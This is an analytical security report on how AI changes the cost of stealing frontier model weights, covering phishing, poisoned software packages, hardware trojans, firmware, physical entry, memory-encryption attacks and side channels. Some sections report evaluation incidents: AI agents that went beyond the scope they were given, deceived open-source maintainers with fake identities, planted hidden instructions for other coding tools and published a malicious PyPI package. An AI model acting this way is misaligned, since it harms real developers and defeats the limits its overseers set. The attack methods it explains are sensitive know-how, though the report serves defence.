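Some of this carries over to phishing, where an attacker also has to answer a stranger's objections in a text conversation and get them to act. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and people largely couldn't tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones, which would help an attacker who lies. Hackenburg and colleagues found no effect on donations about four and a half months later, but a thief needs the effect to last only until the employee clicks.

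The differences are larger, though. The participants had agreed to a paid conversation of around ten minutes, and nobody had told them to distrust the other side. Giving away a few pence of a bonus did them no harm, but an employee who opens the wrong file may lose their job. The AI also did not have to pass as a colleague.

An AI posing as a coworker would lose most of the advantage it had in the experiments, where it won by writing replies of almost 300 words in under a second. No coworker types that fast. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it only matched debaters who had received extra coaching. An attacker would still get a persuader about as good as a trained debater for a few cents. The experiments also provide little evidence about voice calls, where an attacker can use urgency and a familiar manner.

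### One success among many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At the 10% click rate of the German trial, ten emails give a 65% chance of at least one click, and fifty give more than 99%. But a skilled attacker never needed AI to get one click from a company with hundreds of employees. At the human expert's click rate of 24%, ten emails give a 94% chance of at least one click, and writing them takes a little over an hour.

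AI helps attackers more if they cannot write personalised emails themselves. Ten generic emails with a 4% click rate have about a 34% chance of getting at least one click, and AI personalisation would raise that to 65%. Scores of 4 for amateurs and 5 for lone professionals now seem realistic against an average company.

The next table shows the effect of adding safeguards between a click and access to the weights. It assumes that the attacker approaches only employees who are allowed to open the weights, that 10% of them click, and that half of those who click enter a password. The figures for the safeguards are invented: hardware keys stop 49 out of 50 password thefts, and a second person who has to approve access lets through one request in ten.

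| Safeguards | Chance per employee | 10 employees | 100 employees | 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password only | 5% | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Hardware keys | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Hardware keys and a second approver | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Cheap emails raise *n*, and the safeguards lower *p*. With both safeguards in place, an attacker has to approach a thousand employees to have the same chance of success as approaching a hundred with hardware keys alone. Approaching that many people also risks discovery, because a single employee who reports the email can lead the company to block the rest.

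### What a deceived employee can give away

If an account requires a hardware key, an employee has no password or code to give away that would be enough to log in, however well AI writes the phishing email. The key is a small device that holds a secret and never reveals it. At each login it signs a request tied to the website's address, so a signature made on a fake page doesn't work on the real one. A code from a phone lacks this protection, because an employee can type it into a fake page or read it out to a caller.

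Keys do not stop every attack. An employee can still run a malicious file, or authorise a malicious program as the victims of the 2025 calls did. An attacker can also ask the help desk to replace a "lost" key, which is one reason why copied voices matter. If the help desk agrees too easily, keys protect almost nobody, and the invented 49 out of 50 drops towards zero for every employee at once. The formula does not account for this because it treats the attempts as independent. A company can prevent this by replacing keys only in person, where an AI voice does not help the attacker.

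Two-person approval helps only if the second person checks the request. Otherwise, the attacker in effect has to deceive only one person. Two-person approval works better when the approver hears about the request through a separate channel and knows what the work is for, because the attacker then has to invent a pretext that convinces both people.

The simplest safeguard is to give fewer people access to the weights, which Nevo and colleagues recommend along with keeping all copies on a few monitored systems. With hardware keys, an attacker who approaches each person with access once has a 2% chance of success if there are 20 such employees, compared with 63% if there are 1,000, the number Dean assumed for the leading companies. Other employees can still fall for a phishing email, but their accounts only get the attacker into the internal network, and reaching the weights from there takes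 further steps. Czybik and colleagues also put technical limits of this kind ahead of awareness training. In an eight-month randomised trial with 19,500 health workers, training did little to reduce the risk, according to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*.

These limits work because a deceived employee doesn't want to help the thief. But an employee who has taken a bribe, or who got the job under a false name in order to steal, will use their own key and give the approver a plausible reason.

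## Software packages, vendors and tampered hardware

An employee who would never open a strange email may still install a software package that thousands of other engineers use. If a thief has tampered with the package, installing it gives the thief access without anyone having to deceive the employee directly. Security specialists call this a supply chain attack, a term that also covers tampering with chips, servers and network equipment, and breaking into the outside firms that a company trusts with its data.

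AI lowers the cost of poisoning a software package much more than the cost of altering a chip. Poisoning a package requires code, online accounts and sustained effort, all of which AI can supply cheaply. Altering a chip requires someone in the design office, the factory or the warehouse. Nevertheless, Nevo and colleagues gave the two nearly the same scores in 2024.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
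|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code built into the company's product | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to the company's information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The middle row covers both an online service and a network switch. A score of 4 for criminal groups is plausible for hacking a service provider but hard to believe for getting a doctored chip into a server. The score probably reflects the easier attack, since RAND scored the attacker best suited to each route. The two kinds of attack need separate scores now that AI is making one of them cheaper.

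### How a poisoned package reaches an AI company

Programmers build most software partly from packages, which are bundles of code that they download from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Installing one package often installs dozens of others. Installation can also run a package's code immediately, with the permissions of whoever installs it. A malicious package therefore gives an attacker the same foothold as an exploit, even if the victim's own software has no flaws. It typically searches the machine for passwords and keys and sends them to the attacker.

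In May 2026 an attack of this kind reached OpenAI. Mint's *OpenAI says no user data stolen after supply-chain hackers accessed employee devices* reports that attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of JavaScript tools. TanStack said the attackers had taken over its automated build system's permission to publish, without phishing its maintainers or stealing their passwords. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) reports that the attack affected two employees' devices and that the attackers took a limited number of credentials from the internal code repositories those employees could open. The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so the company had to replace those certificates.

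OpenAI found no theft of user data, software code or other intellectual property. It had already replaced its Mac certificates in April, after a system that signs its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, another JavaScript library. A North Korean group had compromised Axios. TeamPCP, the group behind the TanStack attack, offered to sell about five gigabytes of source code from the French developer Mistral AI for $25,000 and threatened to leak it.

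The October attack on LiteLLM, a tool that many AI developers use, began with a file the company accidentally published in May, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The file contained the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file but never cancelled the key, and an attacker later used it to take control of all of LiteLLM's code repositories and release a version that stole credentials. PyPI offered that version for about two hours, and the security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them, so requiring a second approval did not stop them.

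Novaknown's *Four Suppliers Shipped Attacks to Customers; Only Optimizely Says How* (2026) reports that Microsoft's package for building AI agents, which has about 41,000 downloads a week, shipped with a credential stealer in November. Novaknown is a small news site, and its article summarizes what the companies and security firms involved had disclosed.

None of these attacks is known to have reached model weights. Within about four and a half hours of uploading the malicious LiteLLM package, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to, and so probably wanted to run models at the victims' expense. Someone trying to steal weights could use such a package to break in, but would still have to carry out the rest of the theft.

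The attacker also can't choose who installs a malicious package. To target one company, a thief has to pick a package it uses and hope that someone there downloads it while it is malicious. This can be likely even if each machine has only a small chance of downloading it, because a company may have many machines. Suppose 1,000 machines install packages, and each has a one in a thousand chance of fetching the package while it is malicious (both numbers are invented). By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance that at least one machine fetches it is 63%.

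It's hard to tell how much AI has contributed to these attacks. The security company Kaspersky detected 19,484 malicious packages in 2025, 37% more than in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat*. But that rise came before the strongest models, and the count depends on how hard Kaspersky looked. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon says generative AI is already changing what malicious packages look like, and that it blames a North Korean group for the surge in attacks on open-source software. The attackers who compromised TanStack and LiteLLM got in through a trusted build system and a forgotten key, which skilled people can exploit without AI.

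### Agents that attacked packages without instructions

Better evidence of what AI can do comes from tests in which nobody asked it to poison a package. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with seven models and 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took action against real people and organisations in ten runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five.

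Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent people files containing malicious code and planted hidden instructions for other programmers' AI coding tools to follow.

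One agent tried this at one project and failed. AISI could not tell how far the agent believed the people it was deceiving were real. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led agents to believe they could not solve the exercise without going beyond its limits, although some misbehaved even with the right instructions. OpenAI points out that AISI never told the agents what internet use was allowed, and AISI accepts that this may have contributed.

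*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one of the company's own tests in which a poisoned package reached real machines. Mythos 5 was attacking a fictional company and found setup instructions for new employees that included installing a Python package that did not exist. It created a malicious package with that name and published it on the real PyPI. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

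The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The model's code took credentials from the scanner, which the model used to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's automatic defences then removed the package. Early on, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would not be acceptable on the real internet, but it convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

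AISI later tested how often OpenAI's models behave this way in a fully simulated environment. With the filters off, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack outside the agreed scope in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out everything except the listed local systems.

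These percentages reflect both the model's ability to carry out the attack and its willingness to do so. A thief would order the attack, so a model with its filters off would probably complete it more often for a thief than it did unprompted. On the other hand, the model may have noticed that the environment was simulated, and simulated developers may be easier to fool than the maintainer who refused the code in July. The figures also depend on the test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that in results OpenAI published at Astra's launch, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time. AISI's simulations ranked the two models in the opposite order.

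### Taking over a project

The attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, gives an idea of how much human labour AI could save. From late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the tool, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that its sole maintainer was too slow and should accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 released versions containing a backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it about five weeks later because logins on his test machine had become slightly slow.

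That operation took more than two years. An AI agent could write the useful contributions and play all the characters, and one operator could do this at dozens of projects at once. But an agent can't make a maintainer trust a stranger faster, so the operation may still take a long time even if the labour becomes almost free. A state can wait that long, and so can a patient criminal who runs a cheap agent instead of paying a person.

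Creating identities also still takes some money or effort. To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and the first email providers it tried required a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money for one and failed, then found a free provider that didn't require a number. In Anthropic's account, the model seems to have had more trouble signing up than writing the malware. A human thief could have bought a phone number in minutes. But if a registry demanded better proof of identity, each extra persona would be harder to create, and AI would not help much with that.

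A company can wait until a package version has been public for some time before installing it. Even a one-day wait would have kept out the LiteLLM release and Mythos 5's package, which were online for two hours and one hour respectively. A one-day wait would not have stopped the XZ Utils backdoor. Waiting also delays legitimate fixes, and AI can turn a published fix into an exploit within hours, so the company has to let urgent security updates through after checking them by hand. It can also install packages on isolated machines that hold no valuable credentials. A person did this in July with a file from AISI's runaway agent, opening it in a secure environment because they suspected the code was malicious.

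For code built into the product, RAND's score of 1 for amateurs could rise to 2, and its score of 2 for lone professionals could rise to 3. The tests support this, and amateurs now also have ready-made tools. TeamPCP publicly released the worm it used in its attacks and offered contest participants $1,000 to compromise packages with it. Higher scores would go too far, because a compromised package has to reach the right company, and a registry may remove it first. The criminal groups' score of 4 already fits the attacks of 2026.

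### Vendors that hold something useful

Some suppliers put nothing on a company's machines but have access to its information or systems. These include cloud providers, contractors, outside testers and the makers of password managers. RAND scored this route lowest of the three, with 1 for both amateurs and lone professionals and 4 for the most capable states. Breaking into a supplier is ordinary hacking, which AI makes cheaper whoever the victim is. The scores are probably low because it is hard to find a supplier that has something an attacker could use to get closer to the weights.

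Most vendor breaches connected with AI companies have exposed less than that. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-written summary, reports that unauthorised users got into Anthropic's restricted model Mythos through an outside contractor in April 2026. They could use the model, but the entry describes no theft of weights. In November an attacker made the password manager 1Password's servers copy customer records, Novaknown reports, but those records did not necessarily include passwords that a thief could use.

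Vendors can also make mistakes unrelated to theft. Anthropic later found a fourth incident like the three it had disclosed in July. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner, whose environment had an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor the partner knew about. Anthropic ran those tests on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so a thief who took over the partner's test environment would not have found the weights there.

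AI mainly helps an attacker examine more suppliers. A lone professional might have had time for three or four of a company's contractors, while agents could examine all of them, which could justify raising the lone professionals' score from 1 to 2. This doesn't help the attacker if no supplier holds anything valuable, and a developer can check that in advance because it decides what each supplier may see. The company that rents out the computers is the hardest supplier to limit, since the weights must be in those machines' memory when the model runs. RAND recommends hardware that keeps the weights encrypted during use, partly to reduce the number of systems that can expose them.

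### A place in the factory or the warehouse

A hardware trojan is a circuit that someone added to a chip or board without the buyer's knowledge. To insert one, an attacker needs access to the equipment at some point in its life.

| Point of access | What the attacker needs | What AI can add |
|---|---|---|
| Design | An engineer in the design company, or control of its files | Help with drafting the extra circuit and disguising it |
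| Manufacture | A foundry or board factory that cooperates | Some help with fitting the change into the production files |
| Shipping | People or legal power to stop, open and reseal a delivery | Almost nothing |
| Repair | A technician who handles the part | Almost nothing |

Chip design is the most exposed of these stages, because engineers describe circuits in code and keep that code on networked computers. An attacker with AI might get into those files and alter them without entering a building. The change would have to pass the company's checks, and it would go into every customer's chips, so many people would have a chance to find it. Intercepting a delivery lets the attacker choose the victim, but someone has to physically handle the hardware.

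In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025), Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues describe a trojan they built to steal weights from a small wireless device. They assumed the attacker is the company that designs or manufactures the device, or has paid such a company to help. The trojan reads the weights from the chip's memory and hides them in the device's normal Wi-Fi traffic. Each Wi-Fi transmission, or frame, opens with a fixed pattern that helps receivers synchronise. The trojan hides one byte in each frame by slightly changing this pattern, and the devices communicating normally do not detect the change. An accomplice within Wi-Fi range, roughly 30 to 50 metres indoors, records the frames and reassembles the weights.

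The number of frames needed is

*N* × *p* / (8 × *B*)

where *N* is the number of weights, *p* the number of bits that store each weight, and *B* the number of bytes hidden in each frame, here one. A model with five million 8-bit weights takes five million frames. Radio noise corrupts some of the bits. Models tolerate a few wrong ones, and for noisier connections the researchers had the trojan send the weights several times and took a majority vote on each bit. With a fast, stable connection, they estimated that the largest of their four test models would leak within two hours.

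For a frontier model with two terabytes of weights, the same sum gives two trillion frames at one byte per frame. Sending them once would take more than six years at 10,000 frames a second, which is an assumed and generous rate. The attack also needs a radio, but servers in a data centre normally communicate over cables. It assumes that the weights are in one chip's own memory, but a frontier model is spread over many chips and mostly sits in separate memory beside them. Barbaza and colleagues didn't test an AI chip. Their prototype ran on radio boards too small to hold one, so they supplied the weights from outside. They argue that this makes no difference because the trojan only needs to read the memory. The argument is reasonable for small devices but untested for anything larger.

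Two of their results are still relevant to data centres. The trojan added only about 1% to the logic that the radio design used, so a similar circuit would be hard to find in a much larger chip. And a channel far too slow for weights can still carry an encryption key, which the researchers note is what earlier hidden channels of this type mostly leaked. A typical 256-bit key is 32 bytes, which would take 32 frames to send. That leak would be small enough to hide, but in a data centre without radios the trojan would need some other way to send the key out, and the thief would still need a copy of the encrypted weights.

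AI doesn't remove the need for a cooperative factory, and the design work it could save was probably never the main obstacle. Barbaza and colleagues developed their trojan as a university team of five. The best-documented interceptions of equipment also depended on people and authority. Documents that Edward Snowden took from the US National Security Agency, and that the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describe agency staff intercepting shipments of servers and routers on their way to foreign targets, installing devices or software that would report back, and sending the equipment on. In one case the agency waited several months for the first signal. Software could have helped choose the shipments, but people had to intercept and open them.

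The lower classes' scores of 1 and 2 for physically altered equipment can therefore stay the same. If RAND's score of 4 for criminal groups is meant to include altered chips, it was probably too high even in 2024. The states' scores don't change either, because a state with influence over a foundry or a shipping company already has most of what it needs, whether or not AI helps its engineers.

### Firmware

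Firmware is software built into a device to start it up and control its parts. Network cards, storage drives and the controllers that let staff manage servers remotely all run firmware, and their makers send out updates for it. Malicious firmware runs beneath the operating system, where ordinary security software may not detect it, and it can survive wiping the machine and reinstalling everything. An attacker who gets it onto a server gains much of what a tampered chip would provide, without physical access to the server.

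The main protection is a digital signature. A well-designed device accepts an update only if the maker signed it with a secret key. To get past the check, an attacker has to steal the key, break into the system where the maker builds its updates, or find a flaw in the check itself. All three are hacking, so AI should make them easier, as it does for other software. The TanStack attack reached repositories containing OpenAI's signing certificates, although OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused them. OpenAI could replace those certificates within weeks and tell its users to update. A hardware maker may not be able to do that, because many devices leave the factory with the information for checking signatures fixed in the chip.

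Firmware is still harder to attack than a package. Many packages come with source code that anyone can download, while manufacturers often keep firmware source private, and an attacker may need the actual device to test an exploit. AI can help with the private code, as it did with the Windows patches, but someone still has to buy the device and connect it to a computer. That is no obstacle with a network card that costs a few hundred dollars, but the newest AI servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and go mostly to large buyers, which keeps out amateurs and most lone professionals.

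The owner of a data centre can compare the firmware on each machine with the version the maker published, and can keep the controllers that manage servers on a separate network. Neither measure helps if the maker unknowingly signed a malicious version. The firmware on every machine would then match the published version.

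## Physical access, side channels and wiretaps

A thief who can't tamper with a server before delivery can try to reach it once it is installed, by entering the building, picking up signals the hardware gives off, or tapping the cables that leave it. Each route requires a person, a sensor or a connection in a particular place. Nevo and colleagues gave these routes the following scores in 2024.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | What the attacker needs on the spot |
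|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | A person in the room |
| Evading physical access control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | A person at the door |
| Penetrating hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | A person with tools and the device |
| Reaching air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Something that crosses the gap |
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | A sensor nearby, or code on the machine |
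| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | A microphone, or a connection to the line |

Lone professionals have ten times the money and far more skill than amateurs, but both score 1 on every line, so lack of skill is probably not what stops them. The scores also assume an average company, and a data centre with guards, locked cages and a visitor list would be a harder target.

### Getting into the building

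Unlike a browser exploit, entry to a guarded data centre has no market price, so one has to judge the cost from past cases, several of which RAND collected. In London, attackers posing as overnight cleaners put keyloggers (devices that record what people type) on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. In Chicago, robbers incapacitated a guard at a data centre and took equipment worth thousands of dollars, the fourth break-in there in two years. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, cost far more to deliver. According to press reports that RAND cites, its planners set up several front companies and attacked five suppliers to get one mechanic into the plant.

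Equipment is a small part of the cost of physical entry. RAND found an $80 USB stick that types commands by itself and a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip for remote control. Most of the money goes to the people who plan the entry and the person who risks prison by walking in. Suppose, using invented figures, that planning costs $50,000, the person who walks in is paid $200,000 and the equipment costs $1,000. If AI made the planning ten times cheaper, the total would fall by 18%, from $251,000 to $206,000. Making the equipment free instead would reduce the total by less than half a percent.

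AI can do a fair amount of that planning. It can study the building and its contractors, write a cover story, phone the reception desk in a copied voice, and handle the messages with somebody hired for the job. RAND notes that a capable attacker can hire local criminals anonymously, at almost no risk to itself, if the place is easy to break into. A guarded data centre is hard to break into, and a hired burglar who understands that will ask for more money or refuse. So the scores for direct access can stay as they are. The criminal groups' score of 3 probably reflects the employees in that class, who may not need to break in.

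The Chicago robberies appear to conflict with another of RAND's scores, a 1 for criminal groups attempting an armed break-in, since robbers evidently can get into some data centres by force. But those robbers wanted equipment, while stealing weights requires getting a readable file. A violent robbery alerts the owner at once, and stolen drives are useless if the owner encrypted them and kept the key elsewhere.

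Evading physical access control is the physical route most exposed to AI, because modern locks, cameras and alarms run on software. RAND describes it as much the same as finding software flaws in other systems. Its examples include hotel locks that researchers opened with forged keycards, and an intrusion into a camera company that gave activists live video from its customers' premises. Criminal groups scored 4 for finding and exploiting a single zero-day but only 1 for this route, perhaps because someone still has to be on site to use an unlocked door. A score of 2 for these groups now seems defensible, since AI makes the software work easier but not the physical entry.

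A thief can also target equipment that leaves the building, such as laptops and phones in hotel rooms, homes and airports. RAND scores this method 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, and the high scores for states come partly from their legal power. It mentions a NASA employee whom US border officers detained and pressured into letting them search his work phone, and a US commerce secretary whose laptop Chinese agents are believed to have copied during an official visit in 2007. More computing power would not give a criminal group the legal authority to detain someone at a border, or soldiers to seize a data centre. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent armed men into data centres across the country. RAND gives even the most capable states only a 2 for this method because of the retaliation it would provoke.

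### Hands on a server that encrypts its memory

An attacker who reaches the server may still find the weights encrypted. RAND recommends protecting weights in use with confidential computing, which relies on a trusted execution environment. This is a part of the processor that encrypts a program's memory with keys the operating system never has. The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed statement that a genuine chip is running the expected code. The owner of the weights can withhold the decryption key until the attestation arrives.

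Nvidia's H100 chip encrypts its traffic with the main processor but not its own memory or the links between H100s, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the newer Blackwell chips protect the weights in all three places.

In 2025, academic teams published three attacks on the main processor's side of this arrangement. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

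| Attack | Server memory | Price of the equipment | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 (older) | Under 50 euros | Hands on the server |
| WireTap | DDR4 (older) | Up to $1,000 | Hands on the server |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 (current) | Under $1,000 | Hands on the server, and control of the core of its operating system |

The price for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university that developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, puts the cost of the two DDR4 attacks at $50 to $1,000. TEE.fail used second-hand equipment that a hobbyist could buy, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes.

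WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail exploit the same weakness. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text as long as the key doesn't change (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). According to Intel, a WireTap attacker observes the encrypted text and builds a dictionary that matches it to the original data, which works when the data can take only a few values. Battering RAM makes several memory addresses point to one physical location, so the attacker can read and write protected memory. TEE.fail applies WireTap's approach to DDR5. Fixing the weakness requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix because AMD doesn't claim that its design resists physical attacks, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025)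 takes the same position.

These attacks gave researchers the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations. TEE.fail used keys from Intel machines to run AI chips without any protection while still passing the check for Nvidia's confidential computing. A server could therefore appear to protect the weights while exposing them.

Cheaper interposers matter less to a developer that runs its own guarded data centre than to one that doesn't control the building. *TEE Anchor* points out that an interposer has to go directly into the machine, which is difficult at a well-guarded site. With on-premises deployment, though, the outside organisation's staff can open the servers whenever they like, and a cloud provider has similar access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, observes that the design protects against the provider as operator of the software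 but relies on the same company to keep the hardware secure.

A thief could also avoid the guards by buying a server, extracting its key at home, and then trying to get the developer's systems to send the weights to that server. An attestation shows that a chip is genuine, but not by itself whose building the chip is in. Getting the systems to send the weights would take hacking or deception, and AI helps with both. The developer can prevent this by accepting only machines it has registered itself. *TEE Anchor* proposes a similar approach, which adds the organisation's endorsement to the chip's.

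AI might also make hands-on work unnecessary in some cases. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's Milan server processors derive their signing keys. The attack combined a flaw in the firmware of the chip's security processor with another in the controller that guards its permanent secrets. AI can help search this kind of code for flaws, as it can with other firmware. One published attack on one generation of processors is thin evidence of a trend, but software extraction is the part of this route that AI is most likely to change.

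RAND's score for penetrating hardware security includes the difficulty of reaching the device. RAND gave both criminal groups and standard state operations a 3 for getting to a server, but a 1 and a 2 respectively for then defeating its hardware. University researchers have since made memory encryption much easier to defeat, so 2 and 3 look more accurate there, but none of the three attacks depended on AI. The old scores may still be right for purpose-built key-storage devices, which are better protected against someone who opens them.

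### Networks with no outside connection

RAND recommends an isolated, or air-gapped, network at SL5. An attacker has to get a program onto such a network using something portable. RAND cites a report by the security company ESET on 17 sets of malicious tools that did this over 15 years. All of them used USB devices, and ESET suspected that a state was behind every one. Almost half ran automatically when the device was plugged in, and many operated for years before anyone noticed.

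AI can help to write such tools and to find the flaws that let them start running. It might also help with a problem that has always slowed these operations down: the operator can't directly steer a program inside an isolated network. With almost half of the tools, the operator could send commands and receive answers, but only as often as a USB stick travelled back and forth. A program that contained its own AI model could decide what to do next without waiting for commands. This is only a possibility so far, because the models that took over AISI's simulated networks are large and run in data centres, and a model small enough to carry on a USB stick is much weaker.

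Isolated networks are sometimes connected to the outside by mistake. One expert told RAND that this happened about 300 times a year on classified US networks. A malicious program already inside could simply wait for such a connection. RAND adds that a skilled attacker may cause an outage on purpose, hoping that engineers rushing to repair it will connect an outside device. Better software and deception help the attacker in both cases, but the program must first be carried in on a USB stick or an infected laptop. The scores of 2 for criminal groups and standard state operations seem about right even with AI. A developer can lower them by banning removable devices, which is somewhat inconvenient but removes the usual way in.

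### Measuring a signal and making sense of it

A chip's power use, radio emissions and timing vary slightly with the data it processes. A side-channel attack exploits these variations in two steps, which differ greatly in how much AI can help. The attacker first records the variations with a probe on the chip, a nearby antenna or a program on the same machine, then uses statistics and computing to try to recover secret data from the recordings.

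The usual method for recovering weights is correlation analysis. A neural network multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w* and adds the result to a running sum *z*:

*z*ᵢ₊₁ = *z*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ × *x*ᵢ

When the chip overwrites the old sum with the new one, some of the stored bits flip, and the chip uses more energy when more bits flip. An attacker who knows the inputs can try every possible value of *w*ᵢ, calculate how many bits each would flip, and compare these predictions with the recordings from many runs. The value whose predictions correlate best with the recordings is probably the right one. The attacker then repeats the process for the next weight.

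*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) was the first to do this on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. Its targets were two small Nvidia computers of the kind found in cameras and drones. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to the tensor cores, the specialised circuits that large models mainly use.

| Attack | Chip | Model | What the attack recovered | Position of the sensor |
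|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano | EfficientNet, for images | 9,564 parameters from two layers | On the opened device |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano | EfficientNet, for images | 316 parameters from one layer | On the opened device |
| Kraken | Jetson Orin Nano | Two-layer test network | All 288 weights of the first layer | On the chip |
| Kraken | RTX 4090, a gaming GPU | Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model | Ranked guesses for three single weights | One metre away, behind glass |

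The attack in the last row has the weakest result, despite the most alarming setup. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues aimed an antenna at the GPU from a metre away and collected two million recordings. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights, and tried to identify the eighth from 5,106 candidates. The correct value ranked first in one of the model's matrices, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. They call the leak real but say that exploiting it is not yet practical, and they expect metal shielding to stop it.

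Even the successful attacks are far from extracting a frontier model. At one byte per weight, two terabytes would hold two trillion weights, about 200 million times BarraCUDA's 9,564 parameters. Horvath and colleagues needed about five minutes of computing for each 8-bit weight on their own equipment. At that rate, two trillion weights would take about 19 million years, or 19 years on a million such machines. The computation divides easily among machines and will get cheaper. The recording is harder to scale, because a frontier model runs on many chips at once, each with many more processing units than the small computers in the tests. According to the BarraCUDA paper, a large GPU may need several probes.

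A model's later layers may also be harder to recover than its first ones. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, tested this in a simulation that gave the attacker noise-free recordings. Recovering an encryption key took fewer than ten recordings. A working copy of a simple image model took 5,000 recordings with eight layers and 20,000 with eleven, and 200,000 were not enough for a model with 21. They found that the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the number of layers, while the number of weights makes little difference. The eight- and eleven-layer results imply an increase of about 60% per layer. If that rate held, 21 layers would take about two million recordings, and large language models have many more layers. This extrapolation is crude because the tests covered only image models.

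Qaiss and colleagues give two reasons for the difficulty. The first is that a neural network reduces its data to what matters, so its deeper layers vary too little to distinguish one candidate weight from another. A good cipher scrambles its data more and more, so every guess at the key produces a distinct result. The second reason is rounding. In the 16-bit number format that many models use, the next number after 8 is 8.0078, so a chip that adds either 0.001 or 0.003 to 8 stores 8. An attacker therefore can't use the recordings to distinguish two weights that contribute these amounts. Even a little measurement noise raised the number of recordings needed a hundredfold, and with realistic noise the first layer alone took more than ten million.

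A thief needs much less in two cases. First, an approximate copy may be good enough, and Qaiss and colleagues found that it takes orders of magnitude fewer recordings than an exact one. The figures for the eight- and eleven-layer models already reflect this. Second, the target may be a model that a company made by adjusting a published one. With a common technique called LoRA, only a small set of weights is new, and the thief can download the rest. *Kraken* describes such models as the realistic target, but estimates that even they would require trying up to about 20 trillion combinations for each weight. A frontier developer's own models are not built on published weights, so this shortcut doesn't apply to them.

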